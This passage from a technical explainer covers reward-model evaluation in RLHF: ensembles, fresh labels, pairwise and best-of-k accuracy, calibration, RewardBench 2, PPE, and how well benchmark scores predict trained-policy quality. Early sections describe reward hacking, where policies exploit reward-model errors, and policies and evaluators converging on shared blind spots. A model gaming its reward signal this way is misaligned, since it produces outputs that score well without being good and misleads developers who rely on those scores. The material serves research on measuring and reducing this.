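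Reward models that start from the same language model probably share many errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that combinations of reward models hold up better under optimisation when the models come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in the random seed for the final stage of training, but separate pretraining runs are far more expensive. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues concludes that combinations of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

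Some methods take the lowest score in the group instead of the average, so that one model's mistakenly high score can't make a response win. But each reward model adds its own arbitrary constant to the scores for a prompt, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', the lowest score always comes from that model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several DPO-trained policies. It removes the constants by first subtracting each policy's average reward over other responses to the same prompt.

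### Collecting fresh labels

New judgments can show which high-scoring responses are bad, whereas the other remedies rely on information the developer already has. The best place to look for these responses is among the winners. In the example with one bad answer in a thousand, 100 random pairs contain the bad answer 0.2 times on average, while 100 winners of best-of-1,000 contain it about 63 times. The judges do the same amount of work, but the developer has to generate 100,000 answers to find the winners.

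Razin and colleagues' table shows a similar benefit before optimisation starts. Reward models trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ordered 58.7% of pairs of the policy's responses, compared with 66.0% for those trained on the policy's responses. In the bell-curve model, this would raise the best-of-16 gain from 0.48 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on the policy's responses lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses from 76.2% to 63.0%, but drawing half the prompts from each source kept most of the accuracy on both.

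Fresh labels do not guarantee that the process converges. Yu and colleagues point out that collecting examples of good responses is much easier than listing every way to fool a reward model. Each round of labels fixes the errors that the last policy found, but the next policy may find others. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, add that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. This is more likely when a language model supplies the new labels than when people do. Aouad and colleagues derived their scaling law for comparisons chosen in advance, and they leave to future work the case where developers choose new comparisons as they go.

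## How preference models are evaluated

When the list of candidates is fixed, developers can test a preference model simply by holding back some of the judges' comparisons and checking how well the fitted scores predict them. A reward model also has to score responses that don't exist yet, so developers use several measures. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### Pairwise accuracy

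Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 50%, and the highest possible accuracy depends on how much judges agree. In the wine-stain example, even the true scores would match only 82% of individual votes if the votes were spread evenly over the six pairs, because judges sometimes prefer the weaker answer. An accuracy of 68% can therefore be good on matters of taste but poor on mathematics problems.

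The company can test every pair of its four answers. A reward model can be tested on only a small sample of the comparisons it will make, and its accuracy on easy pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones.

### Picking one right answer out of several

Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts for which a model gives its highest score to the best of k candidates. Suppose each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time. To get the highest score, the right answer has to outscore all three wrong ones. If the errors were independent, this would happen $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time.

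A scalar model's errors are not independent, because the right answer has the same score in all three comparisons. If that score is too low, the right answer will probably score below several wrong ones at once. The errors therefore fall on fewer prompts, and the model gets more prompts entirely right than it would if its errors were independent. For example, a model that assigns scores at random has a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Independent errors would give it 12.5% accuracy at picking the one right answer out of four, but its actual accuracy is 25% because each answer is equally likely to get the highest score.

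The size of the effect depends on the errors. If every score has an independent error from the same Gumbel distribution, the Plackett-Luce formula applies, and the right answer comes first with probability

$$\frac{4}{4+1+1+1} = 57\%.$$

If a preference model scores the right answer above a wrong one in 80% of pairs, it can rank the right answer first among four candidates, three of them wrong, on anywhere from 40% to 80% of prompts. The share is 40% if no prompt has more than one wrong answer scored above the right one, and 80% if, on each prompt, either all three wrong answers score above it or none do. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the share is 61%.

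Rare, extreme scoring errors matter more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a chatbot writes 32 solutions to a problem, 16 of them correct, and the reward model has 80% accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The solution it scores highest is correct 80% of the time if its scoring errors follow a Gumbel distribution, and about 94% of the time if they follow a normal distribution, which produces fewer extreme values.

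A developer can measure selection directly instead of guessing at the errors. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of it has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. For every K from 1 to 32, the researchers calculate how often the response that the reward model scores highest among K is correct. If this rate rises and then falls as K grows, that is a sign of overoptimisation, and on a coding test it fell for many reward models. The researchers report the rate at K = 32 as well as the peak, because the peak doesn't show any later decline.

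### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the candidates to which it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the true chance is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

and lower is better. For a true chance of 80%, a prediction of 80% scores 0.160 and a prediction of 95% scores 0.183. Both predictions pick the same favourite, so pairwise accuracy is the same for both.

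Calibration matters to a chess federation that wants to forecast results. It also matters in policy optimisation, which depends on the size of the score margins, but not in best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the candidates. Good calibration on pairs gives no information about the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

### Measures of a whole ranking

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same list. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties it equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is pairwise accuracy over all the pairs, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Spearman's correlation compares each candidate's position in the two rankings. Other measures, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), give more weight to the top of the list, which suits a user who only looks at the first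 few candidates.

The other part of PPE applies such measures to a list of 20 chatbots. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on pairs of the chatbots' answers. The researchers have each reward model vote on the same pairs, then compare the resulting ranking of chatbots with the ranking from the human votes.

A reward model can do well on this test and still be unreliable on single answers. Suppose people prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's 60% of the time, and a reward model reverses 30% of their votes at random. It then prefers A 54% of the time, and over 10,000 votes it will almost certainly rank A first. A bias towards long answers, unlike random mistakes, does not cancel out over many votes.

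### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (2025) applies the one-right-in-four test to 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of the responses come from 20 language models, and people wrote the rest. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. The researchers checked that none of the prompts appear in 20 tests that developers commonly use on trained policies. The last column shows the scores of the paper's highest-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

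| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately | 96.7 |
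| Focus | 495 | The response to the question actually asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | All the right answers, without a strong preference among them | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, which is 84.1 for this model. Each Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Scores in the small domains are also noisy. With 160 prompts, a score of 66.3 has a margin of error of about 7 points.

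A 72-billion-parameter language model used as a judge is next in the paper's table, with 82.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5, although it leads in mathematics with 89.8. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher. Among small reward models, the 3-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues improved with the SAVE method in 2026 reached 76.1.

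Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because the first uses pairs. Before SAVE, the reward model used by Wang and colleagues scored 93.0 on RewardBench and 74.7 on RewardBench 2. Under Plackett-Luce, 93% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 82% accuracy at picking the one correct response out of four, so the change of format would account for about 11 of the 18 points. The rest would come from harder prompts and responses, and perhaps from developers tuning their models to the older benchmark. *RewardBench 2* found some evidence of such tuning, since scores on the two benchmarks were less correlated for other developers' reward models than for those the researchers trained themselves.

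The Ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to be bigger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

Suppose a model gives "red" 3 points, "violet" 1 and "brown" 0.5. The order is correct, but red leads violet by 2 points while violet leads brown by only 0.5. The uneven gaps are harmless for best-of-N, since red is a fine answer. In policy optimisation with β at 1, they would multiply the odds of red over violet by 7.4 and the odds of violet over brown by only 1.6, so the chatbot would learn to say "red" much more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown".

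### How well benchmark scores predict results

The most direct test of a reward model is the quality of the outputs it selects or the models trained with it. This test takes a lot of resources, so researchers have checked whether benchmark scores, which are easier to obtain, predict its results.

Benchmark scores often predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection, where it picks the best of N responses to a prompt. *RewardBench 2* reports an experiment in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a lightly trained open model, because stronger models got most answers right, which left little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong chatbot.

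Policy optimisation gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO, then averaged each trained policy's results on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
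| Three deliberately poor ones, also built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 49.8 worked about as well as any other. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and the policy's result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but it did not help choose among decent ones in these runs.

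The researchers attribute the low scores in the last two rows to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu were trained differently from the same base model, so even a fairly close relative did badly. The results held when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty. They recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model instead of using the published reward model. However, the experiment covered only one starting policy. On the same 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other benchmarks, so switching benchmarks would not have helped.

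### Studies that agree and disagree

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a more encouraging link between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and used each one as the gold standard for the other nine. They measured a policy's success by its gain in gold reward, as a share of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

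Shang and colleagues found a much weaker link in 2026. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The two studies' results probably differ because they compared different sets of reward models. Wen and colleagues' ten differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, so accuracy captured most of the differences between them. Shang and colleagues chose their 13 to cover a wide range of benchmark scores, and public reward models also differ in design, training data and score scale.

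Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users voted on them. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

Shang and colleagues propose a modified accuracy measure, harm-aware accuracy, which uses the policy's average score on each prompt. If a reward model ranks a rejected response above the chosen one, the mistake doesn't count as long as every rejected response scores below that average, because training usually makes such responses less likely anyway. Suppose the policy's answers average 1 point, and the reward model gives the chosen answer −1 and the rejected one −0.5. This ranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

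The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still weak. Razin and colleagues got a correlation of 0.94 by averaging accuracy with reward variance, though only on the six reward models described earlier.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. The reward models didn't see the user's history, so some of their success probably came from judging general quality. Human raters gave the responses that avoided the criteria very low marks on those criteria, but also somewhat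 lower marks for factuality and helpfulness.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark reliably predicts results after training. Its Spearman correlation with those results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But the study ranked only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would score at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's NDCG figures look much stronger, at 0.92 and 0.93, but the earlier benchmarks reached 0.66 to 0.70 despite having almost no rank correlation.

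### Testing on pairs where two models disagree

Two good reward models agree on most pairs, and labelling those pairs doesn't show which model is better. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, a developer needs to label 1,000 random pairs to get about 100 useful labels.

Luo and colleagues therefore look for disagreements before collecting any labels. They gathered 1,000 prompts with five responses each and had ten reward models score every response. They put each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then, for every two models, picked the ten pairs of responses on which the models' margins differed most. This gave them 450 pairs to label instead of all 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the pairs, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The resulting rankings of reward models were stable over five repetitions, while rankings from randomly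 chosen pairs varied much more.

The results differed sharply from those of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in that benchmark's table, came last of the ten, at 24.9% agreement with the judge. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first at 91.6%, although it scored only 75.8 on RewardBench 2.

These percentages differ from ordinary accuracies because the two reward models took opposite sides on nearly every selected pair. One was right and the other wrong, so the ten rates average 50%. A model with a rate of 25% could still be right on the great majority of ordinary pairs. The method for choosing pairs may also affect the ranking, because one extreme score compresses all of a model's other scores on the 0-to-1 scale, and the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores affects the extremes. The test is good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often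 a model will be wrong in normal use. Luo and colleagues used 4,500 pairs chosen this way to raise another reward model's RewardBench 2 score from 56.8 to 59.9.

### Choosing the test candidates

A reward model's accuracy depends on the test candidates as much as the training ones. Wang and colleagues' initial reward model had very different scores on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
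| RewardBench | 93.0 |
| RM-Bench | 80.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 70.7 |
| JudgeBench | 69.2 |
| PPE, human preference | 68.4 |

Held-out pairs from the same sources as the training pairs are usually the easiest test. In the laundry company's data from a strong and a weak chatbot, a reward model that based its scores only on the "Happy washing!" sign-off would get 70% of held-out pairs right. On pairs from two new chatbots that never use a sign-off, it would get 50%. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback also lost accuracy when it scored the policy's own responses.

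Artificial mistakes can also make a test too easy. For its factuality domain, RewardBench 2 collected both natural errors and errors that language models were instructed to make. Reward models missed the natural errors more often. PPE avoids this problem by using only natural errors, with every response to a prompt written by the same model. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the best reward model averaged 69% accuracy. A baseline that judges by length averaged 46%, and only 31% on coding problems.

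Evidence is mixed on whether testing a reward model on the policy's own responses is better. When Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with responses from the policy, the correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs had a middling and a poor response for best-of-N, but a very good and a middling response for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring text. Accuracy also predicted results better when there were more responses per prompt, even if the total number of responses or labels stayed the same.

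The choice of test prompts matters too. In the same study, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on coding or safety pairs correlated at less than 0.3. Matching the subject didn't help in this way for PPO. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs from the policy's own training dataset predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. This fits the idea behind connectivity, that data help only where they resemble the candidates in use.

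### When a sample of rivals reverses the ranking

Recommender systems for online shops and streaming services also rank items from a known list. To test one, researchers often hide a product that a customer bought and check how highly the system ranks it. Ranking it against the whole catalogue can be slow, so many studies rank it against about 100 randomly chosen products instead.

Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 other products, and the measure is how often the hidden product appears in the top 10. System X ranks it first for 20% of customers and around 5,000th for the rest. System Y always ranks it 200th.

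| Test | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 of the whole catalogue | 20% | 0% |
| Top 10 against 100 random products | 20% | Nearly 100% |

System Y ranks about 2% of the catalogue above the hidden product, so a random sample of 100 products contains about two that rank above it. The sampled test makes Y look far better, although the product would not appear in Y's top 10.

Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that this is a general problem. With most measures, sampling can change which system looks better, even on average over many samples. The exception is the probability that the hidden product ranks above a random rival, which is a form of pairwise accuracy. As the sample shrinks, the other measures behave more like this one, so they stop being sensitive to the top of the list. Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling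 and offer corrections for researchers who can't avoid it.

Reward model benchmarks always use a small sample of rivals, so the same reversal can happen. For example, the laundry chatbot could have two reward models. One is the model described earlier, whose only mistake is to overrate a rare bad answer, and the other makes normally distributed errors on every answer.

| | One rare, overrated answer | Ordinary errors everywhere |
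|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 99.8% | 75% |
| Best-of-16, win rate against an ordinary answer | 93% | 84% |
| Best-of-1,000, win rate against an ordinary answer | 37% | 97% |

The first model does better in tests with two, four or even sixteen candidates, but a company that plans to sample 1,000 answers should use the second. Unlike a shop, the company can't test against every possible answer, but it can test with as many candidates as it will use and have people check the winners.

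### Matching the test to the use

| Intended use | Test that bears on it | Result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a fixed list | Held-out votes on all pairs that matter, and whether the order survives resampling the votes | High accuracy on lopsided pairs |
| Forecasting results between listed candidates | Brier score, including pairs that have not met | A correct order |
| Choosing the best of N responses | Quality of the winners at the planned N, on fresh responses from the same language model | Pairwise accuracy, or a test with a smaller N |
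| Training a policy | Short training runs from the intended starting policy, with people or a separate judge assessing the results | A high rank on a general benchmark |
| Accepting answers above a threshold, or filtering data across prompts | Absolute ratings of answers to many different prompts | Any test that compares responses only within a prompt |
| Serving users with different tastes | Pairs labelled by the same users, with what the model will know about them | Agreement with the average judge |
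| Choosing between two reward models with few labels | Pairs on which they disagree, from the prompts the developer cares about | Treating the agreement rate as overall accuracy |
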